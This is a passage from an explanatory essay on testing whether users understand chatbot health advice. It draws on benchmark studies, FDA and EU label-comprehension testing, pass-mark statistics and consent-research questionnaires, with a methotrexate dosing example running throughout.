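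OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT. It describes scores on HealthBench and its successor HealthBench Professional, panels of physicians who compared the model's answers with other physicians' answers, and automated monitors that look for factual problems in live conversations. It also reports that the rate of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI wants responses to be understandable, but in all of these evaluations physicians or software assess the response, not what the user understood. A newer benchmark, described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), also evaluates AI responses, with criteria informed by more than 80 mental health experts.

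How reliably a model grades answers depends on what it is grading. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) compared another model's grades with those of two human reviewers on 100 answers to public health questions. For faithfulness, the model's kappa was 0.64 with one reviewer and 0.71 with the other. For factual consistency, it was 0.06 and 0.17, which is close to chance, though kappa between the two reviewers was only 0.46.

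A dangerous answer can also get full marks on a rubric. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks, had a language model insert one clinical error into each, and graded both versions against the same rubric. The score often did not change. In one example, the inserted error was a dose a hundred times too high. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the HealthBench pairs said in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics worked best when they named the specific fact that was wrong, so they could miss an error nobody had anticipated.

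Developers can fix much of that. Farrow and colleagues caught more errors by adding criteria for known types of error and by checking claims against retrieved sources, although both methods also flagged some of the original answers. These fixes would not help measure comprehension, because even a perfect rubric for replies would give Doreen and Imran the same grade.

### A study that tested the readers

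Output scores might still predict how well the average reader understands. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with a plain-language summary by a human author, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. They prompted it for simplicity in one summary, informativeness in another, coherence in a third, faithfulness to the abstract in a fourth, all four qualities in a fifth, and none in particular in the last. The readers were 150 crowdworkers in the United States with no medical training.

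A reader saw one version of a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, with the summary still in view. The questions were the same for every version. The reader also rated how simple and coherent the summary was. Then the researchers took the summary away and asked the reader to write down everything they remembered. Finally, the reader compared the summary with the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was, and whether it added useful background.

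The AI summaries scored as easier to read than the human ones on all three readability formulas. The human summaries did not score significantly differently from the scientific abstracts, so the formulas did poorly as a measure of plain language. Readers rated human and AI summaries about equally. The only significant difference was that the summaries GPT-4 wrote to be informative got lower ratings for background. The summaries it wrote to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

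Readers of the human summaries did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions, even though the AI summaries scored better on the formulas and the two were rated about the same. Forgetting can't explain the gap, since the readers had the text in front of them.

The result for memory is less clear. The results section shows no significant difference in recall, but according to the discussion, readers of human summaries recalled more. The measure was also crude because it counted the words a reader's answer shared with the summary. By that method, "methotrexate daily, folic acid weekly" would score as well as the correct "methotrexate weekly, folic acid daily."

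Guo and colleagues also checked ten automated metrics that developers use to grade summaries. Some, like ROUGE and BLEU, count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Another, QAEval, generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary. Only QAEval significantly predicted the readers' test scores.

The figure of one metric in ten comes from a strict subset of 459 responses, in which two measures of coherence narrowly missed significance. But in the full set of 1,346 responses, the paper marks six of the ten metrics as significant, though one of them has a p-value of 0.057. The larger sample made associations easier to detect, but they were still weak. A summary score one standard deviation higher on QAEval was associated with test accuracy about 0.04 higher, which is four percentage points if accuracy runs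 from 0 to 1.

Readers' own ratings predicted accuracy about as well, with increases of 0.037 to 0.048 in the strict subset. Readers who rated a summary as clearer tended to do slightly better on the test, even though the average rating hardly differed between the human and AI summaries. The argument about identical outputs does not apply to ratings, because two people can rate the same text differently, and the difference gives a little information about who understood it.

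There are several reasons not to lean too hard on this study:

- GPT-4 is several generations old. Other trials, with other texts, have found that AI rewriting improved comprehension, so the result is not a general verdict on AI writing.
- The researchers collected 1,750 responses and dropped 404 with missing values. For the strict subset they also dropped people who failed an attention check, and everyone outside the middle half of completion times. That rule removes half of the responses by design, including those of slow and careful readers, who tended to score higher. The comparison of human and AI summaries used the full 1,346.
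- Three questions per summary is a short test, and the text of the paper does not put a number on the gap between human and AI summaries.
- A language model, Llama-3, wrote the questions, and people then reviewed them. The paper does not specify which text it wrote them from. If it used the human summaries, their readers had an advantage, because an AI summary could be clear and still leave out the fact in question.
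- The readers were not patients, three-quarters of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and they were reading about research rather than deciding how to take a tablet.

These are good reasons to doubt that people always write clearer summaries than models do, but much weaker reasons to trust formulas and ratings again. Those measures failed to predict the result in this study, and another study would have to show that they work.

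### What the user's messages add

The argument about identical outputs does not cover full transcripts, because Doreen and Imran may type different things after reading the same reply. Sometimes a follow-up message is enough to show a misunderstanding without a comprehension test, as when Imran writes "So methotrexate every morning and folic acid on Mondays?"

In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account of evidence of understanding in conversation. They used the term *grounding* for the way people in a conversation keep looking for signs that the other person has understood well enough for their current purposes. The sign might be a nod, an "uh-huh", or a next remark that makes sense only if the listener followed.

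*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) adapts this account to chatbots and treats two kinds of message as signs of understanding. Acknowledgements, such as "I see" or a repetition of the other side's words, are explicit signs, while follow-up questions are implicit ones because they build on what came before. This is a sensible way to sort ordinary conversations, but for medical advice the content of a message matters more than its type.

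| The user's next message | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "ok, thanks" | The user is ready to move on | Whether the user understood any of the advice |
| "Once a week, got it" | The user noticed the weekly dose | Which medicine the user thinks is weekly |
| "So methotrexate on Mondays and folic acid every morning?" | The user has the schedule right | Whether the user would act on a fever |
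| "If I forget Monday's tablets, can I take them on Tuesday?" | The user is planning around a weekly dose | Whether the user knows the warning signs |
| "Do I take each day's methotrexate before or after breakfast?" | The user believes the dose is daily | Whether a correction would work |
| "I get a fever every winter, so that doesn't count, does it?" | The user remembers the warning but doubts that it applies | Whether the user will accept the answer |

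The questions about Tuesday and breakfast are both follow-ups, but the first comes from a user who has understood the schedule and the second from one who is about to take an overdose.

A transcript is better evidence of misunderstanding than of understanding. A wrong paraphrase strongly suggests that the user misunderstood, unless they mistyped. A correct one is weaker evidence of understanding, because the user can copy it from the screen and it covers only the points they chose to mention. The user's words can also be ambiguous. When participants in *Risk communication in clinical trials* chose a European risk label for a side effect that affects 1 person in 200, 45% chose "common" and 29% chose the official label, "uncommon". A user who types "so it's common, then" may therefore have the right number in mind or one that is far too high.

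The phrase "for their current purposes" also matters because an "ok, thanks" may be enough to end a chat, but taking methotrexate safely for months requires much more understanding. Chatbots often don't check for that understanding. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models made far fewer grounding moves than people and tended to carry on as if both sides already understood each other. It also warns that a chatbot's clarifying questions may make users feel understood even if the information they then get is wrong. A warm thank-you may therefore be evidence only of how the conversation felt.

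### Users who write nothing

Many conversations will end with the chatbot's reply, and the transcript will look the same whether the user understood it perfectly, stopped reading after two lines, or gave up and phoned a pharmacist. It would also look the same for Imran, who would write nothing because he sees nothing to ask about.

*Navigating Rifts* notes that when there is no misunderstanding, a listener by default moves on to the next relevant turn in the conversation. People who have misunderstood without noticing also move on.

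Leaving the silent users out of the count doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 people receive the methotrexate reply and 150 of them write something that reveals how they understood the schedule, 120 correctly and 30 incorrectly. Of those 150, 80% understood, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if every silent user misunderstood, to 97%, if every silent user understood. To narrow that range, the company would have to assume that the silent users resemble the other 150. There is good reason to doubt that, because in the study of emergency patients, most of those who had misunderstood something reported no difficulty.

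### Checking transcript signals against tests

Researchers could check how well users' messages indicate what they understood by testing some of the users. They would draw a random sample of conversations, including those where the user never replied to the advice, and ask the users questions about the advice. People or a language model would label the messages for signs of understanding without seeing the test results. The researchers could then compare the labels with the test results for each piece of advice separately, since a message about the schedule doesn't show whether the user understood the advice about fever.

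*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied a puzzle task and used GPT-5.2 to label messages as requests for clarification, repairs of a misunderstanding, or acceptances. It also recorded whether the finished puzzle matched the target, a measure of success that did not depend on the labels. Studies of medical advice can follow this design, but they have no finished puzzle to inspect, so the comprehension test has to take its place. A language model simulating the users could not replace that test, because someone would first have to check the model's answers against those of real users.

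Suppose 1,000 users take the test, and 200 of them wrongly believe that methotrexate is a daily medicine. The labeller correctly flags 40 of those 200, who wrote something that revealed the mistake, and wrongly flags 8 of the other 800. A flag is worth acting on, since 40 of the 48 flagged users, or 83%, are mistaken. But 160 of the 952 unflagged users are mistaken too. That is 17%, compared with 20% of all users, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a user understood.

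The real figures could be better or worse than these, and they would apply only to the service where researchers measured them. Users who agree to take a test may differ from those who ignore the invitation. A new model may also word its replies differently or ask more questions, which would change what users write back, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison.

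## Deciding what users must understand and setting a pass mark

A comprehension test needs a list of *critical points*, which are the pieces of advice that could cause harm if misunderstood. The methotrexate reply makes about ten separate claims in seven sentences, and users could misunderstand some of them without coming to harm. For example, someone who thinks folic acid is for the joints will still take it.

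### From the advice to a short list

Researchers can start by listing every claim and instruction separately. For each one, they ask what a person who misread it would do and what would happen as a result. People can misread the same advice in opposite directions. One user might take methotrexate too often, while another might be so frightened by the sentence about deaths that they never start it and leave their arthritis untreated.

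For the methotrexate reply, the list might look like this, with the worst harm first:

| What the user must understand | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Methotrexate is the weekly medicine and folic acid is the daily one | The user takes methotrexate every day, which has killed people |
| A new fever, signs of infection, easy bruising or bleeding that will not stop means calling the doctor right away | The bone marrow stops making enough blood cells and nobody treats it |
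| Anyone who takes too much methotrexate needs help right away | The user waits to see whether they feel ill, and treatment starts late |
| The doctor needs to know about new or worsening mouth sores, vomiting or diarrhoea | A side effect gets worse before the doctor can do anything about it |
| Folic acid is worth taking | The user skips it and has more side effects |

Taking the tablets on the same day each week is not on the list because taking a dose a day late matters far less than taking one every day. The order is a judgement, and a rheumatologist might put overdose above the warning signs. The points are ranked only by how much harm a misreading would cause, because nobody knows how often users will misread each one until users are tested.

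The wording of a point matters too. If the list had one line for "one medicine is weekly" and another for "one medicine is daily", Imran would pass both. But he needs to understand which medicine is weekly and which is daily.

Listing what users must understand can also expose gaps in the advice, such as the missing warning about pregnancy. A comprehension test can't fix these gaps, so the company should correct the reply before testing anyone on it.

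Clinicians and patients should both review the list, because clinicians know which mistakes are dangerous and patients may know more about which ones are tempting. A patient with arthritis might point out that people want to take extra tablets on a bad day, which is what one of the men in the safety reports did. Someone like Celia might say that she gets a fever every winter and would ignore the warning about fever.

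It would help if each reviewer rated the harms alone, using written descriptions of what counts as severe, before the group discussed them. In the study Appelbaum describes, physicians agreed more often once they had specific standards, and reviewers may too.

### When every user gets different text

This list was easy to make because it covers one reply. In practice, one user asks how to take methotrexate, another asks only about mouth sores, and a third asks whether an antibiotic is safe to take with the drug. Each gets a different reply, so a single questionnaire would not be fair to all.

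Researchers can avoid this with fixed scenarios, in which every participant gets the same imaginary patient, such as a woman who has just started methotrexate for arthritis. If everyone reads the same stored reply, a wrong answer can't be due to differences in the text, but the result applies only to that reply. If participants instead ask the live chatbot about the patient, the text varies, but they all need to find out the same things. In both cases, they may read less carefully than Doreen because they won't take the tablets themselves, or more carefully because they know they will be tested.

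Another option is to test real users on the points common to all good answers. For example, any good answer about starting methotrexate for arthritis has to make clear that the dose is weekly. Clinicians can write these points once for each common topic. The results are comparable across users and chatbot versions, but the test doesn't cover anything specific to one person, such as the antibiotic.

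The third option is to have someone read the output log of each conversation, pick out the critical points and test the user on those. This is the fairest method for the user and the only one that would cover the antibiotic. But each user takes a different test, so a drop in the average score could mean that users asked harder questions that month.

Taking the points users must understand from each conversation also favors chatbots that say less, because a chatbot loses no points for a warning it never gives. Suppose 1,000 users need the fever warning. The chatbot gives it to 600 of them, and 540 of those understand it. The comprehension rate is 90% among users who received the warning but only 54% among all who needed it.

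A pass mark works best with fixed scenarios before release and a common set of points after release. In both cases, evaluators can use the output log to separate users who misunderstood a warning from users who never got one. Points drawn from individual conversations are better for finding out what went wrong in unusual cases.

### How the United States tests drug labels

Drug regulators have long had to decide what readers must understand. In the United States, people buy non-prescription medicines without seeing a doctor, so they rely on the label for much of the explanation. The FDA sometimes requires manufacturers to run a *label comprehension study*, in which consumers read a proposed label and use it to answer questions about hypothetical situations. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives the agency's non-binding recommendations for these studies.

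The manufacturer first decides which messages consumers must understand to use the product safely and effectively. The FDA calls these communication objectives. The primary objectives have the greatest clinical consequence, such as the dose and how often to take it, or when to stop. Before the study, the manufacturer sets a target level of comprehension for each primary objective, which should reflect its clinical importance. Less important messages, such as advice to keep eating well, can be secondary objectives and need no target.

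Next, the manufacturer tries out different versions of the label and the questionnaire on a small scale. The main study then recruits from the general population, whether or not people are interested in the drug, and excludes as few people as possible. It must include enough people with low literacy to show how they do as a group. The FDA wants literacy measured with a validated reading test because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute.

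Participants can look at the label while they answer. For each primary objective, the manufacturer calculates the share of participants who answered correctly, with a 95% confidence interval. The label passes only if the lower end of the interval is above the target, and it typically has to pass on every primary objective. The manufacturer also reports results by literacy level and has to consider what participants actually said, since someone can choose the right answer for the wrong reason.

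The FDA does not set a numerical target, and it warns that these studies do not predict how consumers will behave. Manufacturers need a study in which people use the drug to measure behavior.

### How the European Union tests leaflets

In the European Union, every medicine comes with a package leaflet unless all the information fits on the pack. The law requires the leaflet to reflect consultations with the kinds of patients who will use it. It does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one, called *user testing*, in an annex:

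1. The manufacturer decides in advance what the key information is, such as how to take the medicine and its significant side effects, and writes usually 12 to 15 questions about it, with the expected answers.
2. An interviewer tries out the questions on three to six people.
3. The interviewer then sees participants one at a time, for at most 45 minutes each. They find the relevant passage in the leaflet and explain it in their own words.
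4. The manufacturer revises the leaflet where people struggled and tests it on new people, until a group of ten produces satisfactory results.
5. Another ten people test the final version, which makes 20 in total.

A leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find each piece of information and 90% of those who find it can show that they understand it. Together, these require 81% of all participants, or 16.2 people out of 20, and the Commission gives the requirement as 16 out of 20. The Commission says results "cannot be aggregated," so every question has to reach that mark.

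The 16 people need not be the same for each question, so a leaflet can pass even if no participant understood every point. If four of the 20 participants fail each of five questions, there are 20 failures, enough for every participant to get one question wrong. A company testing chatbot advice should therefore report the share of users who understood every critical point, as well as the share who understood each one.

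Twenty people is also too few to estimate a rate. If 16 out of 20 answer correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If only 70% of patients could answer a question, there would be a 24% chance that at least 16 out of 20 answered it correctly in a single round. Under the FDA's rule with a target of 80%, all 20 people would have to answer correctly.

The European Commission describes user testing as a development tool that shows where a leaflet has problems, so the small samples make more sense. If four of the first ten people confuse the weekly medicine with the daily one, this is enough to show the leaflet needs work, even without a confidence interval.

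Passing has not guaranteed clear leaflets. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the Commission later concluded that the leaflets' language was often too complex, which particularly disadvantaged older people and people with low literacy. The European Medicines Agency has since drafted a new leaflet template, whose main change is a section for key information (Buch, 2025, *Update of the QRD template*). The agency also planned to test the template with users.

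The consultation requirement seems likely to stay. The February 2026 compromise text of the new EU medicines directive, published by the Council of the European Union, kept the rule that leaflets must reflect consultations with target patient groups. The directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of the reform will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

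Both methods let people look at the text while they answer. That suits the methotrexate schedule, but a chatbot company that uses either method should have people answer questions about the warning signs from memory, because users who forget them won't look them up.

### When text alone is not enough

For some drugs, no label can explain enough for people to use them safely on their own. The FDA's final rule *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets manufacturers apply to sell these drugs without a prescription if they add a safeguard to ensure that the right people choose the drug, that they use it correctly, or both.

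In the FDA's example, a consumer must fill in a questionnaire on a secure website before buying an imaginary Drug X. The website's software calculates the person's risk of a serious side effect from the answers, and only someone with an acceptable score can buy the drug. The questionnaire could also be in a mobile app. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives app questionnaires, phone questionnaires and pharmacy kiosks as examples of ways to confirm that consumers understand the label.

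A label comprehension study measures how many people understand a label, but an app with these safeguards can stop an individual who doesn't. The Drug X questionnaire also reduces what people have to understand, because the software calculates the risk for them. If 15% of users kept confusing methotrexate with folic acid however the company worded the reply, the chatbot could ask each user which tablet they plan to take tomorrow and correct anyone who gets it wrong.

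The manufacturer has to show that the safeguard is necessary and that it works. The FDA expects this to require new evidence, generally including label comprehension studies and studies of people using the drug. It estimates the core cost of developing such a product at $47.3 million, compared with $31.1 million for an ordinary non-prescription drug. Some people will be unable to use the technology, which is one reason the FDA allows a prescription version to stay on the market.

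The rule is a useful precedent for what to do when people keep misunderstanding a text. But it covers drugs and the companies that sell them, so it doesn't set a standard for a chatbot that only gives advice.

### Working out a pass mark

Suppose the company tests the methotrexate reply on 300 users, and 270 of them know which medicine is weekly. That is 90%, but another 300 users would probably give a slightly different result. One standard way to calculate the lower end of the 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

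> lower limit = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who were correct (0.9), n is the number of people (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The calculation comes to (0.9 + 0.0064 − 0.0345) ÷ 1.0128 = 0.861, or about 86%. The upper end is about 93%. The interval gets narrower as more people take the test:

| Correct answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
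| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86–93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

If the company had set a target of 85%, 270 correct answers out of 300 would pass under the FDA's rule. With a target of 90%, the same result would fail, because the true share could easily be below 90%. The company would need at least 281 correct answers, or 93.7%. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the 300 people who agreed to take the test understand medical text better than other users do, the true share could be even lower.

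Requiring several points to pass makes the test much harder. Suppose 95% of all users understand each point. With 300 people and a target of 90%, each point has about an 88% chance of passing. If mistakes on different points are unrelated, the chance that all points pass is about 68% for three points and 53% for five. The chances are better if the same people tend to make all the mistakes. This is a good reason to set pass marks for only the top three points in the methotrexate list, and to report the results for mouth sores and folic acid without a pass mark.

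Averaging the points and setting one pass mark for the whole test would hide some failures, possibly including the one that matters most, although it would be easier. Suppose 96% of users understand what to do about an overdose, 95% the warning signs, 94% mouth sores and 93% folic acid, but only 72% know that methotrexate is the weekly medicine. The average is exactly 90%, yet 84 of the 300 users have the schedule wrong. Counting the schedule twice would lower the average only to 87%.

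An average over people can have the same problem. If 27 of the 45 users with low literacy and 243 of the other 255 users understand the schedule, the overall rate is 90%, but the rate among users with low literacy is 60%.

The target should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. Suppose 10,000 people starting methotrexate read the reply in a year. If 90% understand the weekly schedule, 1,000 do not. Even if 95% of those learn the right schedule from a pharmacist, a doctor or the label on the box, 50 people will take methotrexate every day. If 98% understand the reply, that number falls to 10. Nobody knows the real share of mistakes that would be corrected, but the company can at least write down its guess and calculate how many people would still take the drug daily.

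High targets need large studies. If a company uses an exact method to calculate the confidence interval, showing under the FDA's rule that more than 98% of users understand the schedule would require testing at least 183 people, with no mistakes. A 99% target would require at least 368 people, also with no mistakes.

### The case against pass marks

Any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The European Commission's guideline doesn't explain why it uses 90%, and the Commission accepts that other success criteria may suit other methods. Patients' safety doesn't change abruptly when comprehension goes from 89% to 91%. A fixed mark also gives people a reason to write easy questions, and the Commission forbids "easy or trivial questions" written only to ensure success.

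Testing is expensive, too. When the FDA published its guidance on label studies, HBW Insight's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook* reported experts saying that manufacturers might need significantly larger and more expensive studies. A label can stay the same for years after it passes, but a company may update its chatbot every few months, and a result for the old version might not apply to the new one.

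The most serious objection to a pass mark is that it could keep useful advice from people. Suppose 85% of users understand the schedule after reading the chatbot's reply, but only 75% would understand it from what they would otherwise read. If the company withdrew the reply because it missed a 90% target, the number who misunderstood the schedule would rise from 150 to 250 in every 1,000. The FDA considers the cost of restricting access to drugs. It estimates that people save an average of $33.62 per purchase when they can buy a drug without a prescription, mostly by avoiding the time and cost of seeing a doctor.

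These arguments are strong against applying one pass mark to all medical advice, but much weaker against setting one for a few dangerous points. The FDA's approach already allows the target to vary with clinical importance, and advice that can do little harm may need no target. A company could require 98% for the methotrexate schedule and 90% for the warning signs, and only track whether users know what folic acid is for. It could also run the full study only for high-risk topics and repeat it when an update changes the replies on those topics.

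Even an arbitrary pass mark is useful if the company fixes it in advance. Otherwise, a team that gets 87% on the schedule can easily decide afterwards that 85% was good enough. Fixing the mark also lets other people argue about whether it is high enough.

The company also doesn't have to withdraw advice that misses the pass mark. It can first compare the advice with what users would otherwise rely on. If the chatbot's reply is better, it can stay up while the company rewrites it, adds a question that checks each user's understanding, or tells users to confirm the schedule with a pharmacist before taking the first tablet. If users understand the printed leaflet better than the chatbot's reply, the chatbot should show them the leaflet's instructions instead.

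## Choosing, writing and scoring comprehension questions

Whether a reply reaches its pass mark depends partly on how researchers ask the questions. MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014) tested this with 80 women in Tanzania in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*. Each woman listened to a consent form for an imaginary trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. Half the women, chosen at random, then judged 39 statements about the trial as true or false. The other half answered open questions such as "Why are we doing this study?", and an interviewer ticked off which of the same 39 points they mentioned. The true-or-false group averaged 32.4 points (83%) and the open-question group 23.8 (61%). If the pass mark had been an average of 80%, the form would have passed only with the true-or-false questions.

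The true-or-false scores are probably too high. Of the 39 statements, 27 were true, so a woman who understood nothing and answered "true" every time would have scored 27, more than the average for the open questions. The true-or-false group did better on every topic except the voluntary nature of the trial, where two of the three statements were false. That fits with some women tending to agree with statements, though three statements are too few to be sure.

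The open-question scores are probably too low. One question about benefits covered eight points, and women mentioned 3.6 of them on average, while the other group got 6.6 right. Someone who mentions only free condoms and health checks may still know the other six benefits. MacQueen and colleagues also suspect that cultural or gender norms may have made some women reticent. They had no independent measure of what the women understood, so they couldn't tell which test was more accurate.

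### Seven kinds of question

| Format | What it captures | Cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | What comes to mind without a prompt | Someone has to read or listen to every answer | People leave out things they know |
| Restatement | Whether people can explain a particular point in their own words | The same, plus time for follow-up questions | People can repeat the text's words without grasping them, and shy people score too low |
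| True or false | Whether people can tell a correct statement from an incorrect one | Very low, because software can mark it | Half of all blind guesses are right, and some people agree with everything |
| Multiple choice | Recognition of the right answer | Low to mark, but good wrong options take time to write | The right answer is on the page, and silly wrong options give it away |
| Select all that apply | Recognition of each item on a list | Low to mark, but harder to score fairly | Someone who ticks every box finds all the right answers |
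| New scenario | Application, and also appreciation if the scenario is about the person's own life | Clinicians have to agree on the right answer | People can rely on common sense, and may not do what they say |
| Demonstration | Whether people can carry out the advice | The highest, because it takes staff, props and time | It covers only what people can act out, and they take more care while someone watches |

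A South African study cited by MacQueen and colleagues had a similar result to the Tanzanian one. In it, 59 people, most of them from groups preparing for HIV vaccine trials, took four kinds of test. They scored highest when they rated themselves or answered a checklist, and lowest when they discussed a scenario or described the trial in their own words. *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding* (Lindegger, 2012) also concluded that closed questions appear to overstate understanding, and recommended using both closed and open questions.

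Open questions work only if people answer them in enough detail. In pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), many people on a paid survey platform typed answers too short to be useful, so the main study used multiple choice. Someone about to start methotrexate has more reason to care, but may still not want to type a paragraph for a researcher. An interview gets fuller answers but costs much more.

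A chatbot company could reasonably compromise by having an interviewer ask open questions about the most dangerous point and using multiple choice and scenarios for the rest. If the company can afford to interview only some users, it can ask those users both kinds of question, open ones first, to find out how much multiple choice and scenarios overstate understanding.

### Questions about methotrexate

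These questions test the methotrexate reply, with one in each format:

- **Free recall:** "What do you remember from the advice about your arthritis medicines?"
- **Restatement:** "In your own words, how will you take your methotrexate and your folic acid?"
- **True or false:** "Folic acid is the medicine to take once a week." (False.)
- **Multiple choice:** "Which plan follows the advice? (a) Methotrexate every morning and folic acid on Mondays. (b) Methotrexate on Mondays and folic acid every morning. (c) Both every morning. (d) Both on Mondays." (The answer is b.)
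- **Select all that apply:** "Which of these mean you should call your doctor right away? A new fever; the usual ache in your joints; easy bruising; a forgotten folic acid tablet; bleeding that will not stop." (Fever, bruising and bleeding.)
- **New scenario:** "You took your methotrexate on Monday. On Thursday your joints hurt badly and there are tablets left in the bottle. What do you do about the methotrexate?" (Leave it until Monday.)
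- **Demonstration:** The researcher hands over a seven-day pill box and two bottles of dummy tablets, one labelled "methotrexate, three tablets per dose" and the other "folic acid, one tablet per dose", and asks the person to fill the box for a week. (Three methotrexate tablets go in one compartment, and one folic acid tablet goes in each of the seven.)

The multiple-choice question makes people match each medicine to its frequency, which is where Imran goes wrong, and option (a) is exactly his plan. Here is a much worse question on the same point:

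> According to the reply, how often do you take methotrexate? (a) Once a week. (b) Once a month. (c) Twice a year.

If the reply is still on the screen, a reader can answer by finding the word "methotrexate" and copying what comes next. This works even with nonsense words, since someone told to take blickets once a trome can correctly answer that they should take blickets once a trome. The wrong options are also useless because they leave out the dangerous answer, "every day". Imran could get this question right and still take methotrexate the next morning.

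Questions that people can answer by matching words are acceptable if they aren't treated as a test of comprehension. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* used nine questions, each with three options, one of which exactly reflected the consent document, and counted the answers as recall. To measure understanding, it asked parents to pick the correct interpretations from eight statements, and scored these answers separately.

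Correct answers to factual questions may not show whether people can apply those facts to themselves. Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, gave a true-or-false test to 175 patients and caregivers at a Toronto children's hospital after they watched a video or read a form about a research registry. Participants got about 90% of the 11 factual questions right, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the twelfth question, "are you eligible to participate in the study?"

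People guessing would have got about half right, so many participants must have had the wrong idea rather than no idea. The registry was for one kind of childhood arthritis and most participants were not eligible, so they may have assumed that nobody would tell them about a study they couldn't join. This was only one question, but the median score of 10 or 11 out of 12 doesn't reveal the problem. A test of the methotrexate reply could miss a similar problem with Celia, who can list every warning sign. One question that would reveal it is "It's January and you wake up with a fever, as you do most winters. What do you do?"

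### With or without the text, now or later

People can look at the text while they answer an *open-book* test, but have to rely on memory in a *closed-book* test. Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 people to take one or the other on short texts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. People who couldn't look back scored up to about nine percentage points lower, although they had only just read the text. Even people who could look back answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

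An open-book test can also end up measuring how well people search the text. Guidroz and colleagues noticed this in a pilot with long texts and shortened them. A test of chatbot advice should include some searching, because chatbot users have to search too. Researchers should therefore show people the whole conversation, not just the paragraph with the answer.

Researchers can tell forgetting from misunderstanding with little extra effort by asking a question from memory first, then asking it again with the text in view. Someone who gets it right only the second time had probably forgotten or skipped the point, but someone who reads "once a week" and still plans to take methotrexate every day has misunderstood it.

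Users can look up the schedule before taking a tablet, so an open-book test soon after the chat is suitable. They have to remember the fever warning unprompted, which calls for a closed-book test after several weeks. The wording also matters more after a delay, because asking "What would you do about a fever?" reminds people that fever is important. It's better to ask "Is there anything that would make you ring the doctor the same day?" first and mention fever only afterwards.

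Testing the same people twice makes the later score too high, because the first test reminds them of the warning. Researchers can avoid this by testing different people at each time. But if the users are real patients, everyone should answer the schedule question early, because some of those waiting for a later test could be taking methotrexate every day. The researcher has to correct any dangerous answer immediately. After that, the person's later answers no longer show what the chatbot's reply achieved by itself, so the researcher should count the first answer.

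### Questionnaires from consent research

Researchers who study consent have several ready-made questionnaires. The most useful model is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which Joffe and colleagues published in 2001 for cancer trials. Part A tests knowledge with 20 statements, which people mark "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". In Part B, people rate from 1 to 5 how well they understood 14 aspects of the trial. Each part gets its own score from 0 to 100, which keeps what people know separate from how well they think they understood.

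Atal, Dunne and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, gave an adapted version to 15 pregnant women in an Irish trial of metformin for gestational diabetes. Part A tested knowledge of 13 topics. A correct answer earned 100 points, "unsure" 50 and a wrong answer 0, and the score was the average across topics. Part B asked the women to rate their own understanding, and its score was the average rating minus 1, multiplied by 25. The women scored 72.4 on knowledge and 91.7 on perceived understanding, and all 15 had a higher score for perceived understanding than for knowledge. One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses the two scores.

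The correlation between the two scores was 0.21, which could easily be chance with only 15 women. In the survey of cancer trials, which had 207 participants, it was 0.25. With a correlation that weak, a researcher can infer very little about how much a patient knows from how confident she is.

Patients' low ratings of their own understanding may be more useful than their high ones. The women in Atal and colleagues' study rated their understanding of who would pay if the trial harmed them lowest, at 3.2 out of 5, and only 5 of the 15 answered that question correctly. They rated their understanding of which treatments were experimental at 4.8, but none of them answered the matching question correctly. Asking patients what they find unclear will therefore reveal some gaps and miss others.

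That last question may have been unfair, though. To answer correctly, the women had to disagree that all the treatments in the trial were standard for their condition, but metformin was already a standard first treatment in some other countries. Atal and colleagues suggest that the women knew this from the trial's information. Asking a few people to answer a question and explain their answers would reveal this kind of problem.

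Giving half marks for "unsure" is a poor choice for medical advice because a person who is unsure about every statement scores 50%, the same as a person who is right about half of them and wrong about the rest. Someone who is unsure about methotrexate may ask a pharmacist, while someone who is wrong about it but feels sure has less reason to.

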